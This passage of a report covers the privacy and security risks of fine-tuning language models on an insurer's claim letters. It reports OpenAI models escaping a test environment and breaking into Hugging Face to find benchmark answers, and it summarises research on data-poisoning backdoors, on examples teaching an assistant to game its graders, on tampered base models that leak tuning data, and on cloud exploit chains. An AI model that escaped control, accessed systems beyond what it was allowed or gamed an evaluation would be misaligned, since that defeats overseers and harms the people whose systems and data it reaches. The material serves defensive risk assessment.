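Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also recommend pooling as much data as possible and using the lowest learning rate that achieves the required performance. Each measure helped in their tests, but none was enough by itself. The advice to use more data conflicts with the legal duty to limit personal data, so the insurer shouldn't treat it as a reason to send every letter it has.

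### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of models it might produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less an observer can learn about whether the record was in the training data. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes δ as the probability that the privacy guarantee fails.

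The usual method of private training changes each training step in two ways. Ordinary training computes a gradient, or proposed adjustment to the weights, for each example in a batch and averages these gradients. Private training first clips each gradient g to a maximum length C, by replacing it with g ÷ max(1, ‖g‖/C), which limits how far any one example can move the weights. It then adds random noise, in proportion to C, before updating the weights.

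Noor and colleagues used C = 1, ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. They made 9,600 extraction attempts across the four models, and none succeeded, even for details that had appeared 50 times. Clipping without noise was unreliable. It delayed leakage in Llama 3.2 1B, but the attack still recovered every detail that had appeared 50 times.

The protection reduced accuracy considerably. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the tasks in the training data: sorting news by topic and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

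| Model | News topics, ordinary training | News topics, private training | Sentence pairs, ordinary training | Sentence pairs, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 58.0 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7 | 47.8 | 54.1 | 32.4 |

VaultGemma did no better than guessing among the sentence task's three possible answers. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues likewise found that differential privacy stopped the leakage only when it also removed most of the gains from fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues report a much smaller loss on the hospital records, where the small Llama model kept about nine-tenths of its improvement in writing follow-up plans at ε = 6. But their prompts still extracted an average of 27 names, compared with 46 after ordinary training. The base model also produced names correctly,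 so some of those were probably lucky guesses, which differential privacy can't prevent.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the measured result. At ε = 5, the presence of one letter could make some outcomes about 148 (e^5) times as likely. The guarantee also covers only one record, and a claimant may have written several. For six letters the bound loosens to ε = 30, which is practically no protection. To protect each claimant, an insurer needs a guarantee that treats all of one person's letters as a single record. In a fully managed service the vendor runs the training, so the insurer can get either kind of guarantee only if the vendor offers it.

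Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose an alternative that requires fewer resources and uses their comparison of two models. It penalises a token during training only when the model being trained gives it a higher probability than the one trained on the other half of the data. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. However, the final model is trained on only half of the data, and the method has no formal guarantee.

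### Why unlearning is weaker than retraining

If a record has already influenced the weights, the reliable way to remove that influence is to retrain the base model on everything else. The new model cannot learn anything from the excluded letter, although another person's letter might mention the same facts. Resuming from an old checkpoint would not work for the insurer, because that checkpoint already reflects the letter.

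Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it without the deleted record. One method, UnDial, lowers the model's scores for the tokens it should no longer produce, then trains the model to match the lowered scores. That makes certain answers to certain prompts less likely, but the information may still be in the weights, and a different prompt may bring it out. Checking would require comparing the result with a model retrained without the record, which would make the unlearned model unnecessary.

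Szep and colleagues tried UnDial on the hospital model. The average number of names they could extract, counting repeats, fell from 45.6 to 29.0, but the number of different names barely changed, from 14.0 to 13.8. They applied the method to one group of names and tested it on another, so the experiment shows whether unlearning made the model less likely to reveal names in general, not how well it removes a name that someone has asked to have erased.

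Researchers look for alternatives to retraining large base models because retraining would be very expensive. Repeating a fine-tuning job is far quicker, so the insurer has little reason to settle for a weaker alternative while its vendor still accepts jobs. Once OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, customers will be able to delete the models they tuned there but not retrain them.

### When a model counts as personal data

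The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which Europe's national data protection authorities coordinate, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities can't presume an AI model trained on personal data to be anonymous and must judge each case. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the model's weights even if they contain no readable record of it.

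A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The test covers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It also applies to "any data subject", so a low average likelihood isn't enough. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, for example, cite an audit of medical imaging models in which a membership attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly.

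The EDPB accepts that authorities may demand less testing for a model that only employees can reach than for a public one. The authorities should still consider direct access to the model and people who obtain it without permission. The insurer therefore can't rely only on a filter that blocks names in the assistant's replies, because someone who obtained the weights could run them without the filter.

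The company has to prove its claim that the model is anonymous. The EDPB lists evidence such as steps to reduce personal data before training, differential privacy, and tests against extraction and membership inference. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that attack. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

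The opinion guides national authorities and does not settle any particular case. It also does not cover the GDPR's stricter rules for health data, which apply to the insurer's letters. At the time, the EDPB was planning separate guidelines on anonymisation, so the insurer should check for newer guidance before it relies on the opinion.

### One claimant asks for erasure

Suppose the training file includes six letters a claimant wrote about a back operation, each signed with the same email address. After the assistant has been in use for a year, the claimant asks the insurer to erase everything it holds about them.

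Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in certain situations, for example when a company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Exceptions cover data that the company needs to meet a legal duty or defend a legal claim. The insurer may therefore be entitled to keep the claim file. It would find it harder to justify keeping the training copy or the tuned model, since neither would help it defend the claim.

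Deleting the training data is straightforward if the insurer knows where every copy is. The insurer also has to decide whether it can show that the claimant's data can't be recovered from the model. The data appeared six times over three epochs, which is concerning because Noor and colleagues extracted a substantial share of details that had appeared five times from two of the four models they tested. Those models were small and the researchers knew the exact preceding text, so the figures don't apply directly to the insurer's assistant, but they justify testing it.

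The insurer can run a tougher test than most outsiders because it has the letters. It should prompt the tuned model with the claimant's name alone, and then with each letter after blacking out the personal details. It should ask for the diagnosis as well as the email address, sample many answers, and put the same questions to the base model. If the tuned model answers more accurately, that is evidence that it retains the claimant's data. If the two are equally accurate, that is some evidence of anonymity, but not enough without proof of careful preparation and broader testing.

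The insurer would probably do better to retrain an assistant trained on unmasked medical letters than to argue. It should remove all six letters, check other people's letters for mentions of the claimant, and train again from the base model. Once the new version works, the insurer should have the vendor delete the old one, its checkpoints and any copies. In the meantime, it can block the claimant's name and address in the assistant's output to reduce the chance of accidental disclosure.

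The insurer can handle several erasure requests in one retraining run if they arrive close together, but the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay, so the insurer can't hold them for an annual update. It will also need a record of which letters went into which version of the model. Without one, it would have to search for the claimant's name in its old training files, which it may already have deleted.

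## How outsiders can reach the data or the tuned model

An outsider who breaks into the cloud account where the insurer or its vendor keeps the files can copy the letters directly instead of slowly extracting personal details from the finished assistant. The outsider can also take the tuned weights and run them without the live service's filters.

A fine-tuning service is an attractive target for attackers. A company's most sensitive letters are normally scattered among mailboxes and claim files, but for tuning, someone has collected the useful ones in one place. The vendor also runs many customers' jobs on shared machines, and every training job needs permission to read stored data. Some services accept customers' own code or models, so an attacker can get in by signing up as a customer.

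The customers of a shared service are called tenants. Tenant isolation keeps one tenant's job from reaching other tenants' data or the vendor's own systems. Each job runs under an account called a service identity and can read anything that account is allowed to read, even data that the person who started the job is not allowed to see.

### Google's Vertex AI

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published three sets of findings on Vertex AI, Google's AI platform. One of these, *ModeLeak*, describes two flaws (The Hacker News, November 2024).

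One flaw affected custom jobs, in which customers run their own training code. Google ran these jobs under a Google-managed service identity in a "tenant project", which Google owns and sets aside for one customer. By default, this identity could read, change and delete every storage bucket in the customer's own project, and open every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Anyone allowed to start a custom job could therefore reach all this data. If the insurer had hired a contractor to run experiments on a few hundred masked letters, the contractor could have read the whole claims archive, provided it was in the same project.

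To exploit the other flaw, Unit 42 deployed a malicious model in its own test project. Some model files can carry program code as well as weights, and the code in this one ran with read-only permissions. Those permissions were enough to copy every other model deployed in the project, including the adapters of tuned language models, for which Google's console had disabled the export button. A thief could do little with an adapter made for a closed Google model, but could run one made for an open-weight model outside Google's platform.

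Google fixed both flaws. In these tests, Unit 42 attacked only its own project, so it did not show that one Google customer could read another's models.

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported a similar problem in Vertex AI's service for running AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks). A deployed agent's default identity could read all the storage in the customer's project. No tuning job was involved, but a training file stored there would have been just as exposed. Google changed how it deploys agents and revised its documentation. It also advised customers to replace the default identity with an account of their own that has fewer permissions, so part of the fix is up to them.

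The third report, Hadad's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026), described an attack that did cross from one customer to another, by an outsider working entirely from a separate Google Cloud project. The attack exploited the software kit that customers use to upload their own models to Vertex AI. The kit gave the storage bucket a predictable name and did not check who owned it. An attacker who had already claimed that name could receive the customer's model and replace it with a malicious one in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's systems read it. When the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran. In Hadad's test, the code obtained a credential that could read models from other deployments in the same tenant project and list the victim's BigQuery tables.

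Google fixed this in two releases, on 31 March and 15 April 2026. Customers who had named their own bucket were never at risk. Unit 42 saw no sign that attackers had used the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), and its two other reports describe no real attacks either.

### Hugging Face

In 2024, the security company Wiz found another failure of isolation at Hugging Face, which hosts users' models and runs them on shared servers. Wiz uploaded a model with code hidden in it, and Hugging Face's servers ran the code. Because of a weak default setting, the researchers could then impersonate the server and collect secrets (passwords and access keys) from its cluster of machines. They concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. In a separate Hugging Face service, they could also overwrite other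 customers' packaged applications in a shared store.

Hadad's attack on Vertex AI could work only after a chosen victim uploaded a model, whereas Wiz broke out of its own area into a service that many customers shared. Wiz describes the access it could have gained but does not report opening any customer's model. Hugging Face worked with the researchers to reduce both risks. Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, warned in CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* that any company running customers' models in a shared environment could have similar problems.

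Real intruders have since got into Hugging Face at least twice. In 2024 the company detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored with their applications. It suspected that the intruder had seen some of these secrets, and it cancelled some access tokens, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the insurer's situation because it started with a dataset. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in its dataset-processing software and run code on one of its machines. The intruder then gathered several credentials, spread to several internal clusters over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it had closed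 the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It had found no tampering with public models but was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data.

The intruder was a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were looking for the answers to a security benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets. Between 9 and 13 July they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They worked from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to the internet, but nobody had breached Modal's own infrastructure.

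No criminal was behind this, but one could have used the same weaknesses. Fine-tuning vendors also have to open files from strangers. A plain JSONL file is less dangerous than a dataset that comes with its own loading code, but the vendor's software still has to read it safely.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can't get into the vendor's systems may still be able to influence what the model learns through data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training set that teach the model unwanted behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A poisoned claims assistant might draft sensible replies for months, then recommend full payment whenever a letter contained the trigger phrase.

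Even 20,000 good letters may not cancel out the effect of a few bad ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

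The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and repeated some of the tests on GPT-3.5-turbo through its public fine-tuning service. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the dataset. The Llama models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the problem.

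Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A model tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

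Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the odd behaviour depends on the task or the name, and training on them favours the task. The clean lists show the task without the odd behaviour, so a model trained on both links the behaviour to the name.

That experiment depended on the same base model writing the examples and learning from them, a condition that letters written by people would not meet. But Clarke and colleagues also saw the effect in other settings. They tuned the model on 600 requests from Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book, and 8.1% of its answers to Michael on general questions then read as if written in the 19th century. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised that share to 71.9%. In a test with harmful behaviour, the poisoned examples showed an assistant following an instruction to game the rules used to grade its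 work. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

If a contractor delivers 2,000 letters, the insurer can't show they are safe by tuning a trial model on that batch alone. It has to test a model trained on the full training mixture, and even that test may not include the trigger.

Policyholders write half of every training example, so in principle any of them could plant a phrase. But they don't write the replies, which are what the model learns to produce. The attacker Souly and colleagues studied could edit whole examples. The insurer should therefore worry more about people who can change the file: a contractor who cleans it, an employee, or an intruder with write access to the bucket. The researchers note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, but that few studies have examined how practical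 such an attack would be.

Later training on clean data sometimes disables a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers planted a backdoor by altering some of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests. A round of clean preference training then disabled the backdoor.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted in a base model's original training data could become more effective after tuning. With 0.1% of that data poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 0.2% of prompts before tuning. That share was 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 24.2% after preference tuning and 20.0% after reinforcement learning. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the final share was at most 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but they suggest that a base model can pass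 a test before tuning and misbehave afterwards.

### Tampered base models

A dishonest model provider could also build a base model that leaks its customers' tuning data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained open-weight models to repeat their training prompts when given a secret instruction. After the researchers tuned these models on new data, as a customer would, the secret instruction made the models repeat prompts from that data.

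Zhang and colleagues recovered up to 76.3% of the prompts in a set of 5,000 examples word for word, and up to 94.9% when they knew which words the prompts began with. The attacker needed no access to the weights, only to be able to question the finished model and read its answers. An earlier attack, published by Feng and Tramèr in 2024, required access to a model's inner layers.

The tampered models did as well as untampered ones on general tests, and the attack also worked on models tuned with LoRA. Asking a model directly to repeat its training prompts exposed some of the tampering. In one comparison, this recovered 26.7% of the prompts from a tampered model and 4.6% from a normal one. But when the researchers used a nonsense phrase as the secret instruction, the direct request recovered only 6.2%, so a tester would have had little reason to suspect tampering. Training for more epochs could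 make the leak worse. Differential privacy reduced it but, as usual, made the model less useful.

The attack works because the training software calculates the loss on the customer's prompts as well as on the replies, which is the default in several open-source tools. The insurer's prompts are the policyholders' letters, and it can ask the vendor whether the loss includes them. If the vendor calculates the loss only on the handlers' replies, the model is much less likely to memorise the letters, although it could still memorise details that the replies repeat.

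Keeping the claims assistant closed to the public also reduces the risk. An outsider could still hide the secret instruction in a letter, but a claims handler would read the assistant's draft before anything was sent.

These are laboratory results, but impostor repositories have also appeared in practice. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes a repository that posed as OpenAI's and became popular on Hugging Face in May 2026 before anyone noticed that it contained malware. A team that downloads a base model in a hurry could also download a fake.

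### Which defences the customer controls

| What can go wrong | Defence | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| A job reads storage it has no need of | Narrow permissions for the job's identity | The customer, if the vendor lets it supply the identity |
| A malicious model copies other models | Separate projects for experiments and live models, with few people allowed to deploy | The customer |
| A job sends data out over the internet | A private network connection | The customer, if the vendor offers one |
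| Nobody notices an intruder | Access logs and alerts | The customer for its own storage; the vendor for its machines |
| Someone alters the training file | A signed dataset | The customer, until it hands over the file |
| The base model is malicious | A base model with known origin | The customer chooses the model, but must trust its maker |
| Another customer breaks out of its area | Tenant isolation | The vendor |

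On Bedrock, the insurer can take two measures, either of which would limit the damage from a compromised job. It can create a dedicated role for each kind of job, as AWS advises, with permission to read the training and validation data and to write to the output bucket. It can also run the job through a private network that has no route to the internet and connects only to the insurer's storage. Using the insurer's own encryption key does not replace these measures, because a running job can decrypt the letters.

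The insurer digitally signs the training file once someone has checked it, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. A valid signature doesn't prove that the letters were clean when the file was signed. A managed service may not check the signature, so the insurer should check it just before submitting the job.

A similar check can confirm that a downloaded base model is identical to the copy its maker published, but it can't show what the maker did during training. For models that a customer imports into Bedrock, AWS strongly recommends Safetensors, a file format that holds only weights and can't run code. That format would block the hidden code that Wiz and Unit 42 used, but not a backdoor in the weights.

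The insurer can use access logs to see who opened its bucket, but not what happened to the copy on the vendor's machines. A customer also can't normally test its isolation from other tenants, since trying to break out would mean attacking the vendor. The insurer can ask when outside specialists last tested that isolation, what they found, and whether its jobs share machines with other customers' code, but otherwise it has to rely on the vendor's assurances.

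## Whether vendors may reuse customer data and tuned models

The vendor must be able to read the insurer's letters to train on them, and it usually has its own products to improve, so it has both the access and a motive to reuse them. In a January 2024 post, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wrote that companies hosting AI models for others have a "continuous appetite for data" that can conflict with their duty to protect what customers send them.

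Most vendors respond to concerns about reuse with some version of "we don't train on your data", which rules out one kind of reuse but may leave four others open.

### Five kinds of reuse

The vendor could add the insurer's letters to the training data of a model that all its customers use. The model's responses to other people might then include details from the letters.

The vendor could also offer the tuned model to other companies. A rival insurer, for example, could use an assistant already tuned to answer claims letters, and the vendor could sell it without accessing the original letters again.

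A vendor could also train a different model on the tuned model's outputs, which is called distillation. The claims assistant writes new drafts every day, and a model trained on enough of them would learn much of what the handlers taught the first one. A ban that covers only "training data" doesn't prevent this. Vendors also try to protect their own models from distillation. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, for example, forbids customers, with limited exceptions, to develop competing models from its models' output.

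Usage records, such as request counts, timings and training settings, are a less obvious source of information for vendors. They normally don't contain the customer's documents, but FTC staff warned that a vendor could use them to work out a customer's size and growth. A vendor with thousands of customers can also learn from these records which training settings work best.

Finally, the vendor may review content to detect abuse of its service. This need not involve training a model, but it exposes the letters to software and sometimes to people. A policyholder's account of an assault could easily set off a filter meant for something else.

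### What the terms forbid and allow

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) contains the firmest promise not to use customer content "to develop or improve our technologies". Microsoft and OpenAI make similar promises but allow reuse with the customer's permission. The table compares these terms with those of Fireworks AI. A dash means that the vendor neither makes a promise nor claims a right on that point in the documents cited, though it may do so elsewhere.

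| Kind of reuse | Microsoft, October 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 to July 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab, January 2026 | Fireworks AI, undated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training shared models on the data | Only with permission | Only if the customer opts in | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Offering the tuned model to others | Forbidden | Forbidden | – | – |
| Training another model on its outputs | Only with permission | Only if the customer opts in | Forbidden | Forbidden by default |
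| Learning from usage records | – | – | Allowed for any lawful purpose | Kept for debugging, performance, security and billing |
| Reading content to detect abuse | Allowed, with limits | Allowed | Allowed | – |

Small differences in wording can change what a vendor may do with customer data. Microsoft promises not to train "any generative AI foundation models" on a customer's fine-tuning data without permission. That promise alone would still let it train something smaller, such as a fraud detector. A broader promise on the same page covers improvements to any Microsoft or third-party product, which would rule this out if training files count as "Customer Data". Google's wording is also broader. An answer to Nabaraj_Subedi in *Privacy on Gemini Finetuning*, a thread on Google's developer forum, quotes Google Cloud's terms as ruling out the use of customer data for "any AI/ML models" without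 permission.

The promise from Thinking Machines Lab covers "Customer Content", which includes datasets, prompts and outputs. The definition doesn't list tuned models, and the clause on closing an account mentions stored weights separately. The insurer would probably have to rely on the general duty of confidentiality to stop the vendor from offering the insurer's adapter to a competitor.

The same company claims to own usage data "solely and exclusively". It may use the data to develop new products, and may share it with others in aggregated or de-identified form. Usage data excludes customer content, but the line between the two isn't always clear. For example, a loss curve is technical information about a training run, but the vendor calculates it from the letters.

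OpenAI spreads its promises over several documents. OpenAI (2026) tells customers on its business privacy page that custom models are "yours alone to use". ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, captured a similar statement in July 2026 in *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*. A forum thread, *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?*, quotes that statement in full, including a promise that OpenAI won't use a customer's tuned model to train other models. The insurer should have the same words put in its contract.

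All three of the larger promises allow abuse checks. Microsoft's software looks for signs of abuse and may select a sample of prompts and answers for review. By default, other AI models review the sample, and Microsoft employees step in where necessary. The employees can open only content that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees are also based there. Microsoft says the automated review doesn't train its systems on customers' content. Some customers can apply to turn off human review, although the software may continue checking.

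OpenAI lets authorised employees read stored API data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, according to the wording that ConductAtlas captured. It also gives specialised contractors access. Willing (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that in August the company previewed a way to check for risky activity without keeping prompts or answers. That would help with new letters sent to the assistant, but not with the training file, which OpenAI has to store.

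### A discount with nothing left to discount

An organisation's owner can give up some of this protection by switching on a setting that shares its fine-tuning data with OpenAI, which may then use the data to train and evaluate its models. In return, OpenAI charges less for running models made by reinforcement fine-tuning on shared data and offers up to seven free evaluation runs a week, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*.

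Both benefits appear to have ended. Users in another forum thread, *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, say that o4-mini was the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for the tuned version of o4-mini and 30 November for the evaluation platform. If OpenAI kept to those dates, customers can no longer run a tuned model at the lower price or use the free evaluations. OpenAI still offers some organisations free daily tokens for sharing ordinary API traffic, but not for tuned models or fine-tuning jobs.

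The data-sharing setting can stay on after the benefits end. A company that switched it on in 2025 and still runs supervised jobs may be sharing its training files without getting anything in return, so it should check the setting before sending another file. Switching it off stops further sharing but doesn't remove data from models OpenAI has already trained.

The insurer should never have used the offer, because OpenAI asks customers not to share sensitive or confidential information. OpenAI also treats sharing as confirmation that customers have the necessary permissions, and nobody had asked the policyholders for theirs. Accounts with zero data retention can't opt in, which gives the insurer another reason to apply for zero data retention.

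### Why a customer might trust these promises

The case for trusting a vendor is roughly that the contract forbids reuse, customers would find out about a breach, and a breach would cost the vendor more than the data is worth. If all of this is true, even a vendor that cares only about money will honor the contract.

The contracts forbid most training of shared models, but the wording leaves gaps. OpenAI promises not to use customer content to develop or improve "the Services". A model built for internal research and never sold might fall outside that phrase. The agreement also allows OpenAI to use content as necessary to "prevent abuse", and it is unclear whether that covers training an abuse detector. In a version for US government buyers, OpenAI accepts stricter terms. It may not use the content "to train any models" or otherwise "for commercial advantage" unless the customer agrees. The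 training ban has an exception for work done solely for that customer, such as fine-tuning.

The May 2025 agreement limits OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, as far as the law allows. If the insurer had paid $60,000 in that period and an engineer copied its letters into the wrong dataset by mistake, the insurer could recover at most that amount, even if informing its policyholders cost ten times as much. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so OpenAI could owe far more if it decided to train on the letters in secret.

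Losing business would probably hurt a vendor more than paying damages, since few companies would send files to a vendor they knew had trained on other customers' files. But this is a strong deterrent only if those companies find out, and they might not, because disputes under the agreement go to binding arbitration, which is usually private.

### Whether a breach would come to light

The insurer can see its own files, its loss figures and the assistant's answers, but not what the vendor feeds into its other models. OpenAI instead offers a copy of its latest independent audit reports once a year, on written request.

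OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists several security standards, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The auditor might check that only approved staff could open the storage that holds customers' files. ISO/IEC 27001 certification means that a company has a working system for managing information security.

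The audit doesn't involve searching the vendor's training sets for an insurer's letters. If management approved the training team's access, the team could reuse the data without violating any access control. OpenAI also hires outside testers to look for ways to break into its systems, but their tests don't check what OpenAI itself does with the data. The insurer should check whether the audit report covers fine-tuning, and whether the auditor tested any control that keeps customers' files out of the vendor's own training runs. Beta services are a particular weak spot because OpenAI says they haven't had the same auditing.

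The insurer can also prompt the vendor's later models about its letters, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that the vendor hadn't trained on them. The email study described earlier found that attackers rarely recover details that appeared only once in a base model's training data. The signal for membership inference would also be much weaker in a large shared model that saw each letter once than in a small tuned one.

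The insurer can run a better test if it plants a fake record in the training file before uploading it. It invents a policyholder, generates 1,000 random twelve-digit reference numbers, and puts one of them, picked at random, in the file several times with the invented name. It keeps the other 999 secret. When the vendor releases a new general model, the insurer compares the probabilities the model assigns to each number after that name. If the model was not trained on the file, the planted number has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. If the model writes out the whole number unprompted, that is almost certainly not a coincidence, because a blind guess would succeed once in a trillion attempts.

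This test can expose reuse but can't rule it out. The vendor might have removed duplicates or personal details before training, as OpenAI says it tries to do with its training data. Or it might have trained on the assistant's drafts, where the number never appeared. The comparison also needs token probabilities, which a vendor may not provide. Even a clear match wouldn't prove that the vendor broke its promise, because someone else could have stolen and published the file.

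Misuse often comes to light through people, and this can take years. According to the FTC, the dating site OkCupid violated its privacy policy in 2014 by giving nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, an unrelated company that makes facial-recognition software. Clarifai's founder had asked for the photos, and some OkCupid executives were investors in Clarifai. The FTC began to investigate after a New York Times article in 2019, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match denied and concealed the sharing, and it had to go to court to obtain information. It settled the case in March 2026. Clarifai, which the FTC didn't accuse of wrongdoing, confirmed the following month that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them.

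OkCupid's data sharing stayed out of the news for about five years, even though two companies knew of it and had exchanged emails about it. That delay should also worry customers of fine-tuning vendors, because a vendor that reused their files internally would leave no such evidence outside the company. An employee might still reveal the reuse, especially at a vendor with a large staff. The insurer would be relying mainly on that possibility, and on the vendor's fear of it, because neither an audit nor a planted record is likely to show whether the vendor had reused its files.

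### What the FTC would do about a broken promise

In *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*, posted on 9 January 2024, FTC staff warned companies that sell access to models against secretly using customers' data to train models, "be it directly or through workarounds" (title and date from Crowell & Moring's *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance?*, 2024). A promise counts wherever the company makes it, including in advertising, and leaving out an important fact can be as unlawful as making a false statement. The warning also covered business customers, and the staff added that taking their commercially valuable information could break competition law as well.

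The post reminded vendors that the FTC had made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition, which it sold to businesses under another name, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. The FTC required it to delete the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos. In December 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its facial-recognition images and algorithms, and also to tell third parties to delete theirs.

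Deletion takes away what the company gained by breaking the rules, so it deters much better than an order not to break them again. The FTC now seems less willing to use it. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador said data and algorithm deletion "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though all options remained available. The FTC announced the OkCupid settlement on the same day. It required the companies only to stop misrepresenting their privacy practices, with no deletion or payment. Reuters notes that the FTC had no power to fine them for the alleged violations. The public learned that Clarifai had deleted its models from the company's reply to Lori Trahan, a member of Congress.

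The commission has also become more cautious about regulating AI in general. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that customers could have used to produce fake reviews. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has pulled back from cases about what AI tools can do but still pursues companies that lie about them. One recent target, Workado, allegedly claimed that it developed its AI-text detector on a broad range of writing, when the underlying model had been trained mainly on academic texts.

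A vendor that trained on customers' letters after promising not to would be misrepresenting its service, and the FTC still brings such cases. The insurer could reasonably hope for an investigation, but it shouldn't count on the FTC to make the vendor destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### New terms and new owners

A vendor can also change its promise instead of breaking it. OpenAI's current default came from a change that benefited customers. Before that, OpenAI could use API data for training if customers had sent it before 1 March 2023, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*. OpenAI could change the default again in a way that gives customers less protection.

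In February 2024 FTC officials warned AI companies not to change their policies to allow new uses of data they already held. The officials said a business that collected data under one set of promises can't "unilaterally renege on those commitments", according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). The warning doesn't stop a vendor from setting new terms for files that customers upload later.

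A signed contract may not protect the insurer from changes to OpenAI's website. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a web page updated on 13 November, prevail over the customer's agreement if the two conflict. The November version gives OpenAI no right to train on API customers' files. However, anyone who shares a "GPT", a customised version of ChatGPT, gives OpenAI an irrevocable licence to use, modify and distribute it, which shows that such a page can introduce a broad licence. At Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, a signed enterprise agreement overrides the web terms.

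A vendor's promises can also lapse when the contract ends. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does not include the ban on reuse or the confidentiality clause in its list of clauses that survive termination. The insurer would depend on OpenAI's duty to delete the insurer's content within thirty days, which does survive, and on a clause that limits OpenAI's rights in customer content to what it needs to deliver the service. Thinking Machines Lab's duty of confidentiality lasts for five years after termination, or indefinitely for trade secrets, but a diagnosis stays sensitive for much longer than five years.

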